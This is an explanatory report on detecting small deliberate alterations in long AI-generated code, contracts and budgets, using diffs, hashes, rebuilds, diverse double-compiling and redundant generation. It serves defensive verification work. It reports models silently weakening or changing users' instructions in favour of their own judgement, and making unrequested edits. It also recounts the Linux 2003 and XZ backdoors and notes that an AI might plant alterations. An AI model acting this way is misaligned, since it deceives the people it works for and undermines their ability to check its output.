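# Detecting small targeted alterations in very long AI-generated artifacts

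## What a small targeted alteration is

A small targeted alteration is a deliberate change in one place in a long piece of work, such as a code base, contract or budget, that makes the work serve someone other than the person who asked for it. Auditors, lawyers and software engineers have long dealt with such changes, and each profession has its own ways of finding them. AI systems have made the problem larger because they can now produce work in days that is too long for anyone to read closely.

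The *artifact* is the work being examined. An *alteration* is a deliberate change that makes the artifact differ from what the requester asked for, and an unintended difference is an *error*. An alteration may come from the AI system that wrote the artifact, from someone who trained or instructed that system to make it, or from a person who gained access to the files afterwards. Most detection methods work on the finished artifact, so they apply no matter who made the change.

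### How long the artifacts are

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one very long artifact. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and works at Anthropic, whose model Claude did most of the writing. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. Over 11 days in May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated it into Rust, at a peak rate of about 1,300 lines a minute. The change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. Someone reading 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 250 working days to read it once.

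Sumner read much of the Rust alongside the Zig but relied mainly on other checks. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million assertions, had to pass on all six platforms before the merge, and it did. The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working), all since fixed.

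One of the 19 was caused by a single number. Bun keeps a list of long file names and extends it in blocks. Each block held 2,048 entries in the Zig code but only 64 in the Rust code, where nobody had replaced a placeholder. This cut the maximum number of file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the limit and crashed. A comment directly above the number described it as a stand-in, so the reviewers may well have accepted it as temporary. This was an error in the sense above, since nobody meant any harm. But it resembles a small targeted alteration, because one wrong constant in a million new lines remained after two rounds of review and a clean run of the tests.

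### Small, targeted and deliberate

An alteration is *small* if it changes little of the artifact. It is *targeted* if it is placed where it produces a particular result for a particular party and leaves the rest of the artifact working. It is *deliberate* if someone made it on purpose, which distinguishes it from an error. Deliberateness is the hardest of the three to establish, since the same wrong character can be accidental or intended.

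A 1985 court case has all three. John Hand, a lawyer, lost his job at the retailer Dayton-Hudson, which offered him $38,000 to give up any claims against it. He brought his own release to the signing, modelled on the company's but with exceptions for claims of age discrimination and breach of contract. The company's agent signed it. Hand's intent is on record because he later admitted that he had prepared the document "knowingly and deliberately". The US Court of Appeals for the 6th Circuit (1985) upheld a finding of fraud and held the parties to the original meaning.

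Some courts have been less strict. Adams's *Making Sneaky Changes to a Contract Before Signing It* describes a dismissed employee of the fashion house Chanel who changed "including" to "excluding" in a release, so that it no longer covered discrimination claims. Chanel, which said it had not noticed the change, paid her $14,940 in severance. When she sued for discrimination five months later, the court did not accept the release as grounds for dismissing the case. The two sides disputed whether she had pointed out the change with a sticky note. If she had, the same two-letter change would not count as a secret alteration.

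### Edit size and effect size

*Edit size* is how much of the artifact changed, and *effect size* is how much the change matters when someone uses the artifact. The alterations that matter here have a small edit size but a large effect size. A misspelling repeated on every page, by contrast, is a large edit with almost no effect.

In code, a standard example dates from November 2003, when someone broke into a server that held a secondary copy of the source code of Linux, the operating system kernel, and added two lines to a function called `wait4`. *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explains that the lines looked like a routine check for a forbidden combination of options. Such a check would test whether the user's identity number equals zero, which takes a double equals sign in the language C. The added code had a single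 equals sign, which *sets* the number to zero. User zero is the administrator, so any program that called `wait4` with that combination of options would have gained complete control of the machine. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, put the size of the edit at "two lines of code out of five million" in an email reprinted in Miller and Barr's *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt*. Readers of CITP's account pointed out that writing one equals sign for two is a common slip in C, so the break-in is much better evidence of intent than the code.

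The Wisconsin governor's partial veto is a cleaner case, though it is lawful and entirely public. The governor may strike individual words and digits from spending bills before signing them. *The Wisconsin Governor's Partial Veto* (Champagne, Duros and Kasper, 2019) recounts that in 1975 Governor Patrick Lucey struck the word "not" from the phrase "not less than 50%" in a provision on tourism advertising, which turned a floor into a ceiling. Two years earlier, he had cut a $25 million borrowing authorisation for highways to $5 million by striking the "2". Stafford Law's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Governor's "400-Year Veto" and Affirms Expansive Partial-Veto Power* reports on a 2025 ruling that upheld a veto that extended a two-year period to about 400 years by deleting digits.

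In financial records, an edit can leave an amount unchanged and only move it to a different account. WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, paid other networks to use their lines, and these fees were an expense that reduced the year's profit. According to a complaint the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed in June 2002, WorldCom's managers moved about $3.055 billion of the fees for 2001 into capital accounts, where companies record long-lived assets. This turned a loss of $662 million into a reported profit of $2.393 billion. WorldCom's *Report of Investigation* gives a total of $3.852 billion in transfers for 2001 and the first quarter of 2002.

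WorldCom is an imperfect example because the sums were so large, about 17 per cent of the year's line costs. The same mechanism works with far smaller sums when a result is close to a threshold. A firm with costs of $100 million and a loss of $10,000 shows a profit once it moves $11,000 of those costs. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejects exclusive reliance on accountants' rule of thumb that a misstatement under 5 per cent is too small to matter. It says a small misstatement can be important if, for example, it turns a loss into income, allows a firm to meet the terms of a loan or triggers a manager's bonus.

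Intent also matters under the bulletin. It does not by itself make a misstatement important, but managers who misstate a figure on purpose presumably expect readers to care about the result. *Auditing Standard No. 14*, from the PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, similarly allows that an intentional misstatement can matter even if the amount is relatively small. The same reasoning applies to code and contracts. Errors can occur anywhere, and many do little damage, whereas someone making a targeted alteration chooses where to put it. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters, and a check that ignores small differences will miss some of the most harmful ones.

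### A budget with one wrong amount

We can compare the methods using one invented example. A city council asks an AI system to prepare a budget of 10,000 lines, 200 for each of 50 departments. Each line lists a purpose, a recipient and an amount, and the amounts total $500 million. One line, a payment to a repair contractor, should be $40,000 but is listed as $90,000. The rest of the budget is correct.

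The edit changes one digit in one of 10,000 lines. The $50,000 difference is 0.01 per cent of the budget, far below any 5 per cent threshold, but it more than doubles the contractor's payment.

### What the checker has to compare with

How a checker could find that line depends on what they have besides the artifact. Software testers call any means of telling a correct output from an incorrect one an *oracle*, and the difficulty of getting one the *oracle problem*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains that for most real programs, the right answers are not available in advance and take a lot of effort to work out by hand. Contracts and budgets raise the same difficulty. A checker will usually be in one of four situations.

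An alteration is easiest to find when the checker holds a *trusted original*, a copy known to be correct. Suppose the council had already approved the budget and wanted the system only to move it into a new format. Software could then compare the two versions line by line and flag the $90,000. The Linux change was found this way. Larry McVoy's company, BitMover, ran the server and kept its own copy of the files. Every night a script computed a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole content, for both copies and sent an email if they differed, so nobody had to notice the missing equals sign. McVoy (2003), in the email *Re: BK2CVS problem*, reported that his team had found and corrected the change in less than 24 hours. Chanel also had a trusted original, since it had drafted the release itself. One commenter on Adams's post, who used to close nearly 400 deals a year, described running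 a document comparison whenever the other side had control of the text.

Often there is no original, but someone can repeat the process that produced the artifact. If the system built the budget from the departments' written requests, the council can have it built again from the same requests and compare the results. An *independent derivation* is a second version whose maker has not seen the first. *Redundant generation* is the practice of having several models or runs produce the same artifact so that the results can be compared. In *differential testing*, a similar method for software, testers run two programs that ought to agree and treat any disagreement as a possible fault. These methods can miss an error if the versions are all wrong in the same way. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) criticises one such technique for assuming that incorrect programs will differ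 from one another, which may not hold. The same fault in versions that were meant to be independent is a *common-mode failure*. For example, if every run gives the same wrong figure of $90,000, comparing the runs will not reveal the error to the council.

A third possibility is that there are *relations that have to hold*, either within the artifact or between it and something outside it. If the council voted a sum for each department, the checker can add up the altered department's 200 lines and find that they exceed its sum by $50,000, without needing a second budget. This is *reconciliation*, and the separately held sum is a *control total*. The counterpart in code is an assertion, a condition that the output must meet. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* gives the example of a program that identifies leap years, where any year reported should be divisible by 4. That assertion would catch a program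 that reported 1901. A relation can catch only the changes that break it, so the assertion would miss a program that reported 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year.

Finally, the checker may have *only a general idea of what was wanted*. Suppose the council had simply asked for a sensible budget that kept the libraries open. No document gives $40,000 as the right amount for the repairs, so someone has to read the line and judge whether $90,000 is reasonable, perhaps after asking for a quotation. Barr, Harman and colleagues explain in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automatic oracle, a person has to decide whether the software's behaviour is correct. A language model can now do some of the reading. When each line takes a lot of work to verify, the checker can examine a random sample, but the sample may miss the altered line.

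Real artifacts often belong to more than one of these situations. Bun's Zig code defined what the Rust code should do, but the two languages differ too much for software to compare them line by line, so Sumner had to rely on tests, which check relations that must hold, and on readers.

### How experiments measure a check

Researchers usually measure a check with *planted changes*. They take artifacts they believe to be sound, insert changes into some of them, and run the check on all of them. Because they know where the changes are, they can score every answer. The counts below are invented and assume 200 budgets, half of them with one changed amount.

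| | Check raises a flag | Check raises no flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One amount changed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No amount changed | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The *detection rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of altered items that the check flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it flags, here 5 per cent. Both figures are needed to judge a check, since one that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

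*Localisation* means identifying where the change is. If the check also named the right line in 60 of its 80 correct flags, it detected 80 per cent of the changes and localised 60 per cent. Methods differ in how precisely they locate a change. A mismatch between two checksums of the whole budget shows only that the budget has changed somewhere. A department's control total narrows the search to 200 lines, and a line-by-line comparison identifies the exact line.

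How widely an experiment's results apply depends on the kind of change planted and the unit counted. A check that finds 80 of 100 altered amounts may find far fewer deleted "nots". The table counts whole budgets, but many experiments count lines, functions or clauses, and a rate that looks excellent for single lines can be useless for a whole budget. If a check wrongly flags one in every thousand sound lines, it will raise about ten false alarms in a sound budget of 10,000 lines, and at least one in practically every such budget.

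## Comparison with a trusted original or an exact rebuild

A checker who holds a trusted original can avoid most of those false alarms. Software compares the two copies in full and flags only the differences. The comparison does not depend on the artifact's meaning, so it finds one changed digit as reliably as a missing chapter.

### Hashes, diffs and parsed comparison

The quickest check uses a *cryptographic hash*, a checksum designed so that nobody can find two different files with the same value. A program reads the file in blocks and mixes each block into a running result, so every character affects the final number. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 256-bit number whether the file is one page long or a million. Changing $40,000 to $90,000 in the council's budget would flip about half of those bits.

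The council's clerk would compute the hash when the council approves the budget and again for any later copy. Different hashes mean the files differ, while matching hashes mean they are identical for all practical purposes. Files that share a hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has found a pair for SHA-256. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under an older standard, SHA-1. The clerk also has to store the hash where nobody who can edit the budget can change it, since that person could otherwise replace both.

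A hash mismatch does not show where the change is, although a separate hash for each department would narrow the search. The clerk needs the full original and a *text diff* to see the change. A diff program looks for the longest sequence of lines that appears in both versions in the same order. It reports every other line as removed from the old version or added in the new one. In the budget, 9,999 lines match, and the diff consists of the old line with $40,000 and the new line with $90,000. Because the program aligns the versions first, an extra line near the top does not make every later line look different.

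The length of the artifact hardly matters in this kind of comparison. Eugene Myers published the best-known diff algorithm in 1986. Its running time grows with the length of the files multiplied by the number of differences, so one change in a very long file is an easy case. The reader only has to check the differences. If one line was altered, the reader checks two lines, the original and the altered version, whether the file has 10,000 lines or 10 million.

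Diffs become hard to use when the versions differ in many harmless ways. If an AI system changes quantities such as "200 g" to "0.2 kg" throughout a recipe collection, a text diff flags every quantity. *Parsed comparison* removes such differences. A parser, a program that breaks text into its meaningful parts, turns each recipe into records with an ingredient, a number and a unit. The software then converts the units to grams, matches the records by ingredient and compares the numbers. For code, the parser builds a tree of statements and expressions that omits most spacing.

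| Original | New version | Text diff | Parsed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 g flour | 0.2 kg flour | Different | Same |
| 200 g flour | 2 kg flour | Different | Different |
| $40,000 | $40,000.00 | Different | Same |
| $40,000 | $90,000 | Different | Different |
| `uid == 0` | `uid==0` | Different | Same |
| `uid == 0` | `uid = 0` | Different | Different |

A parser misses changes to anything it wasn't written to record. A recipe parser that records ingredients but not oven temperatures will accept a change from 180 to 280 degrees. Word-processor files contain a lot of structure that readers never see, and *WordEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that edit Word documents, exposes failures that comparisons of the visible text or of screenshots miss. It makes sense to compare hashes first, since a match means no further checks are needed, then to run the parsed comparison, and to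 use the text diff for whatever the parser skips.

### What should stay the same in an edited document

People often ask an AI system to change an existing document. The old version is then a trusted original for everything the user did not ask to change. *HyperEdit* (2025), which presents a method for training language models to edit text, requires an edit to follow the user's intent and preserve the rest. A checker can test the second requirement by comparing the two versions, which should be identical outside the part the user asked to change.

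Suppose the council asks for a revision of the libraries' 200 lines, and the altered $90,000 repair payment belongs to the parks department. Software can run a diff and set aside every change in the libraries' section. The change to the repair payment remains, and it breaks the rule however small it is. The rule can't identify bad changes within the 200 lines, so someone has to read them, but they are 2 per cent of the budget.

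Some requests affect the whole document, such as renaming one party throughout a contract. The checker can make the same replacement in the original with ordinary software and compare the result with the AI system's version. The two should again be identical. Software can also prevent unrequested changes by taking only the requested part from the model and copying everything else from the original.

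Without such enforcement, models often break the rule. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this with 400 short Python functions, after inserting one or two small bugs into each. They therefore knew the smallest correct edit in every case, and it never changed more than two lines. The models frequently repaired the bug but also rewrote much of the function. In one example, where changing a single line was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same tests as the one-line repair.

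On average, the models' working repairs changed about a fifth more of the code than necessary. When the researchers added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the excess fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on their scale, and slightly more repairs worked. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed its behaviour because it was already making the smallest edits. In a blind audit of 100 large rewrites, the auditors judged about 18 per cent of the cases they could decide to be valid alternative repairs, so not all of the excess is bad work. But every line changed unnecessarily gives someone looking for an alteration another difference to read, so a request for minimal edits makes the later check easier.

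Prose has the same problem. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models revise essays that people wrote in 2021, before such models were widely available. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models significantly altered the essays' meaning. One of the study's measures represents each essay's general meaning as a list of numbers and tracks how far those numbers move. This gives good evidence of a consistent shift across many essays, but an editor would need a text diff to find which sentence to restore.

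### DELEGATE-52

The largest test of whether models preserve documents over many edits is DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026. It tests 19 models on documents from 52 professional domains, including programming, crystallography and music notation. Each edit can be undone, so the original document serves as the trusted reference and the researchers did not have to prepare a correct version of every edit by hand. For example, a model might reorder a report's sections, record the old order in a separate file, and then be told to restore it. If the model does both steps perfectly, the final document matches the original.

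Each test chained ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, and the model had no memory of earlier interactions. A parser written for the domain then compared the result with the original. The documents were short, about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model also received some irrelevant files.

By the end, the best models then available, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the content. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a reply to the discussion that followed, gives a range of roughly 19 to 34 per cent for strong models. Python code was an exception, at less than 1 per cent.

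Models often completed a round trip almost perfectly and then lost ten points or more in a single one, and these large failures account for about 80 per cent of the total damage. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. A word count might expose the deletions but not the errors. Longer documents were also damaged more. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4 per cent of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 per cent of those of about 10,000.

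The researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4. This is limited evidence against tools, because the set had no dedicated command for replacing a single passage, which coding agents commonly have. A model that can run code can change one line without retyping the others, but one that writes out a whole file still has to reproduce every line. Microsoft calls the setup simplified and says it does not represent production systems, which can add verification steps and specialised tools.

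DELEGATE-52 also shows why a checker should not rely on a general similarity score. The researchers rescored 9,851 parser-scored results with general-purpose methods and computed rank correlations between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The best general method, asking GPT-5.4 to judge how similar the two versions were, reached 0.63, but 0.47 on the harder half, where both versions had roughly the same length. Methods that count matching characters or words reached about 0.40. Those methods penalised harmless rewording, while the model judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked similar but contained serious errors.

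If the budget's 10,000 lines average 50 characters, it has 500,000 characters, and changing one digit leaves it 99.9998 per cent identical to the original. No sensible threshold on overall similarity would flag that change, but a diff would, because it lists differences instead of averaging over them.

DELEGATE-52 measured errors that nobody had asked the models to make. A parser would flag a deliberate change to the same field just as readily. But after 20 careless edits, a deliberate alteration would be one of many differences, and a reader might well attribute it to carelessness too.

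The models in the test are now several releases old, and they had been improving quickly. Within OpenAI's GPT series, the final score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 per cent over the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Current models probably do better, but later benchmarks suggest that the problem remains. On the 210 document-editing tasks in *DocOps* (July 2026), performance fell substantially when tasks were longer or required the model to preserve a document's structure. In *WordInferBench* (November 2026), which tested the editing of Word files, common failures included formatting changes that spread to unrelated objects and structural changes to objects outside the task. The best system in that test ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the results are weak evidence about the newest models. Nine people who did the same tasks by hand were only about as accurate as the best system on individual attributes,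 so an unwanted difference is not evidence that a machine made the edit.

### Exact rebuilding

A checker who has no trusted copy of the artifact may still have trusted inputs and a fixed procedure for turning them into the artifact. Software is the main example. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a *binary*, the file that a computer runs. Most users receive only the binary. To check it, someone can compile the source again and compare the result with the distributed binary.

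Comparison with a rebuild works only if the same source always produces exactly the same binary. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as the compiler recording the time or processing files in whatever order the disk returns them. A *reproducible build* removes these sources of variation. The publisher releases the source, the build instructions and the exact versions of the tools, several parties build the program on their own machines, and everyone compares hashes. Developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, began working towards reproducible builds in 2013. When two builds differ, a program called diffoscope unpacks both files and shows where their contents differ, which is another use of parsed comparison.

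A match proves that this source and these tools produce the published binary. If someone had altered the binary after it was built, or only on the publisher's build machine, the rebuild would not match. A match does not show that the source is sound, because every rebuild will include any altered line in the source. The method also assumes that the people rebuilding are independent and that their tools are sound.

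Parts of a budget can work the same way. If a script calculates the amounts from the departments' requests, the council can run the script again and expect identical figures. The council then has to check the script and the requests, but the script may be only 200 lines long when the budget has 10,000. If a language model writes the amounts directly, a second run may legitimately give a different budget, so the council needs other methods to compare the two.

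### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, explains why the assumption about tools is a serious one. People usually compile a new version of a compiler with an older one. Thompson described a compiler that alters certain programs as it translates them, including new versions of itself. Such a compiler would pass the alteration on from version to version even though no source code contained it, so reading the source would not be enough to find it.

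Reproducible builds do not solve this problem on their own, because they are vulnerable to common-mode failure. If everyone who rebuilds a program uses the same altered compiler, they all get the same altered binary and the hashes match.

David A. Wheeler, an American software security researcher, proposed an answer called *diverse double-compiling* in a 2005 paper and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. It needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler from a different origin. The simplest case is a compiler that can compile its own source:

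1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler itself, and confirm that this reproduces the suspect binary exactly.
2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. The result is a new binary, which will not match the suspect one, because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions.
3. Use this new binary to compile the same source once more.
4. Compare the result of step 3 with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

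The binary from step 2 looks different from the suspect compiler but should behave the same way, because both came from the same source. The two should therefore produce identical output when they compile the same source. If the suspect compiler contains something that its source does not, its output will include that too, and the comparison in step 4 will fail.

Wheeler proved formally that a match means the suspect binary corresponds to its source, provided that compilation is deterministic and that the machine and the comparison program are trustworthy for the purpose. The second compiler must also translate this particular source correctly, without an alteration that would affect the result. It need not be good in other respects, so an old or very slow compiler will do. To escape detection, whoever altered the suspect compiler would have had to alter the second one in a matching way,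 and the checker can make that less likely by choosing a second compiler with a separate history.

In his thesis, Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The comparison exposed the corrupted compiler. Mismatches can also come from ordinary compiler bugs, as the first ones did in Wheeler's earlier trial on a small C compiler. A match does not show that the source code is safe, so the source still has to be reviewed or come from somewhere trustworthy.

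### Two cases: Linux in 2003 and XZ Utils in 2024

Comparison was almost perfectly suited to detecting the 2003 attempt to alter the Linux kernel. Software generated the secondary copy from the main repository, so the two were supposed to match every night, and nobody had to judge whether a difference was reasonable.

If the added lines had entered the main repository, though, software would have copied them to the second server, and the nightly check would have found no difference between the two copies. The kernel's safety would then have depended on the people who review incoming changes.

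XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression programs included in most versions of Linux. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL database developer who works at Microsoft, was measuring performance on a test machine when he noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login attempt that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took about 0.8. He traced the delay to the XZ Utils compression library and found that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the computer. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release of version 5.6.0. By then the affected versions had reached several test editions of Linux but few of the stable ones that most servers run.

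The change was in the release files that the XZ project itself distributed, although Freund at first suspected that someone had altered Debian's own package. A build script in those files contained lines that were missing from the project's public repository. A diff between the two would have listed those lines on the day of release. But many projects' release files legitimately include material that the repository lacks, because tools generate it when developers prepare a release. Readers therefore expected the two to differ, and no routine check flagged the differences.

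Reproducible builds would not have helped at this point either, because anyone who compiled the altered release files twice would have obtained the same altered program twice. The missing check was an exact rebuild one step earlier, in which someone generates the release files from the repository by a fixed procedure, compares them with the published ones, and asks for an explanation of any differences. Even that would have exposed only part of the harmful material, because some of it was also in the public repository and would have appeared in both sets of files.

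Comparing two copies exposed the Linux alteration within a day but played no part in the discovery of the XZ one. In both cases, the files existed and anyone with access could have compared them. Unlike the developers of XZ and many other projects, the Linux developers had made sure that their two copies would be identical unless something was wrong.

### Work that has no original

Comparison is a nearly perfect check when a trusted original exists and covers the whole artifact. It finds every difference, however long the artifact is, and takes little effort. But people mostly use AI systems to produce new work, such as a contract with no approved earlier version or a program with no existing binary to check a rebuild against.

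Models sometimes depart from instructions in such work. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 business requests each, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8 per cent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 per cent, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8 per cent. On legal requests, the rate was 70.8 per cent for the two Claude models and 19.9 per cent for the others.

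These changes are closer to alterations than the failures in DELEGATE-52. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models on 65 of these changes, about three-quarters of the replies contained an admission that the model had substituted its own judgement. Such admissions are only moderate evidence of intent, because a model may generate a plausible reason when questioned that played no part in the original choice.

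In tests like this one, the request serves as a small trusted original. If it specifies payment within 30 days and the draft allows 60, a checker can find the mismatch by comparing the two. But a request of a few hundred words sets only a few of the terms in a long contract, and the model generates the rest.

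## Generating the artifact again and comparing the versions

A requester who has no original for those remaining terms can use redundant generation and have the contract written a second time. The council can do the same with its budget. Suppose a second system works from the departments' requests and lists the repair payment at $40,000. The mismatch with the first budget does not show which is right, but it gives someone a reason to check the repair request.

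The second version has to be generated independently of the first. A model that has seen the first budget may copy the $90,000 from it, and the two versions would then agree even if the figure were wrong.

### Comparing behaviour and values

An exact rebuild should reproduce the original byte for byte, but two sound versions written from scratch differ almost everywhere in wording. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) scored programs written for the same task from 0 to 1 on their similarity in wording and structure. C++ programs from different models averaged 0.55, and those from the same model averaged 0.76. A text diff of two such programs would be very long, and most of the differences would be harmless. The checker therefore compares the programs' behavior, or the values in the documents.

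Two versions of a program can be compared by running both on the same inputs. If two models each write a program that calculates local tax bills, the council can run both on the same 100,000 households. Where one bills $2,310 and the other $2,130, at least one is wrong, provided that the request settles what the household owes. Ordinary requests leave much more open than specifications in Djinnlang, a programming language that has a model turn precise specifications into code. In the tests that *Djinnlang* (2026) describes, agents running Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra separately implemented three specifications and proved that their programs met them. The two programs for each specification could differ only in speed, so any difference in their output would have been a fault.

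For a table of allocations, software matches the lines by department, purpose and recipient, then compares the amounts. It can't match them by position because the two versions may list them in a different order. The comparison usually needs a tolerance, because one version may round where the other does not. Knight and Leveson describe a similar check on the Airbus A310 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Two separately written programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs continued to differ by more than a set threshold.

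Any change smaller than the tolerance goes unnoticed. If one version lists $40,000 for an item, a tolerance of 5 per cent would flag $90,000 in the other version but accept $41,900. Across the whole $500 million budget, differences that each stay within 5 per cent could add up to $25 million. It is safer to allow only for rounding, and to limit the total difference as well as the difference on each line.

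Contracts need an extra step. A model, or sometimes a person, first turns each draft into a list of who must do what, by when and for how much, and software then compares the lists. The clauses below are invented.

| Term | First draft | Second draft | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | "within 30 days of the invoice date" | "Invoices fall due thirty days after their date" | Same |
| Liability cap | "$1 million" | "twice the annual fee of $500,000" | Same |
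| Notice to end the contract | "90 days" | "30 days" | Different |
| Late payment | "2 per cent a month" | No clause | Missing from one |

Extraction is the weak point because an exception buried in a definition will not be compared if both lists omit it. The checker can reduce that risk by having the software quote the source sentence for each item and print every sentence that produced no items.

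Two versions can also differ for legitimate reasons. If the request did not mention a notice period, 90 days and 30 days may both be reasonable. A council that asked only for a sensible budget could receive two versions that disagree on thousands of lines, with the altered payment somewhere among them. The requester can avoid this by settling open choices, such as prices, staffing levels and notice periods, in writing before either version is generated. Nogueira and colleagues dropped six programming problems from their study because each allowed more than one valid output.

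### Disagreement as a sign of error

In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a checker can learn solely from disagreement between programs. They had 16 models write ten programs for each of several hundred short Python tasks, ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task, and recorded whether any two gave different outputs. They then used known correct solutions to find which tasks had incorrect programs.

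If every input has a single correct output, then when two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is therefore at most the sum of each program's probability of being wrong, which is twice the model's error rate. If the error rate is zero, the programs never disagree, so comparing them never raises a false alarm. This argument does not apply to a loosely specified contract, where an input can have more than one correct output.

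On average, the check flagged 69 per cent of the faulty tasks in one benchmark, MBPP, and 66 per cent in the other, HumanEval. The number of programs made a large difference, as these detection rates for GPT-4o show:

| Programs compared | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Comparing against a single second version, the minimum amount of redundant generation, found well under half of the faulty tasks. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised the rate only from 68 to 74 per cent on MBPP and from 66 to 72 per cent on HumanEval. This suggests that in many of the missed tasks all the programs made the same mistake, which no number of inputs would expose.

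Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than disagreement. On MBPP tasks where Valentin and colleagues saw no disagreement, the average error rate was still 19 per cent, compared with 30 per cent over all tasks. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer difficult four-option science questions 50 times each. For 77 per cent of the questions, at least 80 per cent of its answers agreed, but the majority answer to those questions was wrong 48 per cent of the time. Newer models get more of these questions right, but asking the same model again is still a poor way to find a mistake that it makes consistently.

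### Independence

Two versions are independent with respect to a change if the probability that one contains it is the same whether or not the other does. Suppose each of two budgets has a 1 per cent chance of containing the same incorrect $90,000 figure. If they are independent, the chance that both contain it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent.

If the versions are correlated, the chance is higher. For two events with the same probability *p* and a correlation *r*, the probability of both is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.3, this is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00307, or about 0.31 per cent, which is roughly 31 times the probability without correlation.

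| Correlation | Both versions carry the change | Second carries it, given that the first does | Comparison exposes the change in the first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 0% |

The last column is the detection rate. Even with a 31-fold rise in shared changes, comparison would still expose about two-thirds of all changes. The method becomes useless only as the correlation approaches 1.

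Versions can become correlated in several ways. They may share a specification, so that a wrong figure or an ambiguous sentence misleads both. Their models may have learned the same common mistakes from the same public code and documents. Or the same model may have written both with the same aim. A model that misreads a figure by accident may read it correctly next time, but one trained to favour a particular contractor will probably do so again.

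Multiplying the two probabilities, as in the first row, is appealing because it requires no knowledge of any of this. Engineers based safety arguments on this multiplication before anyone tested it on a large scale.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. This *majority voting* is very reliable if the versions fail independently, because two of three good programs will then almost never be wrong at once.

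John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at their universities, the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from a carefully checked reference program's.

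Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it fail in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the shared faults, and every shared fault they had examined occurred in programs from both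 universities, even though the teams had worked separately.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they rejected independence only for this one program and warned that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not say that voting fails to help.

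### The repetition with coding agents

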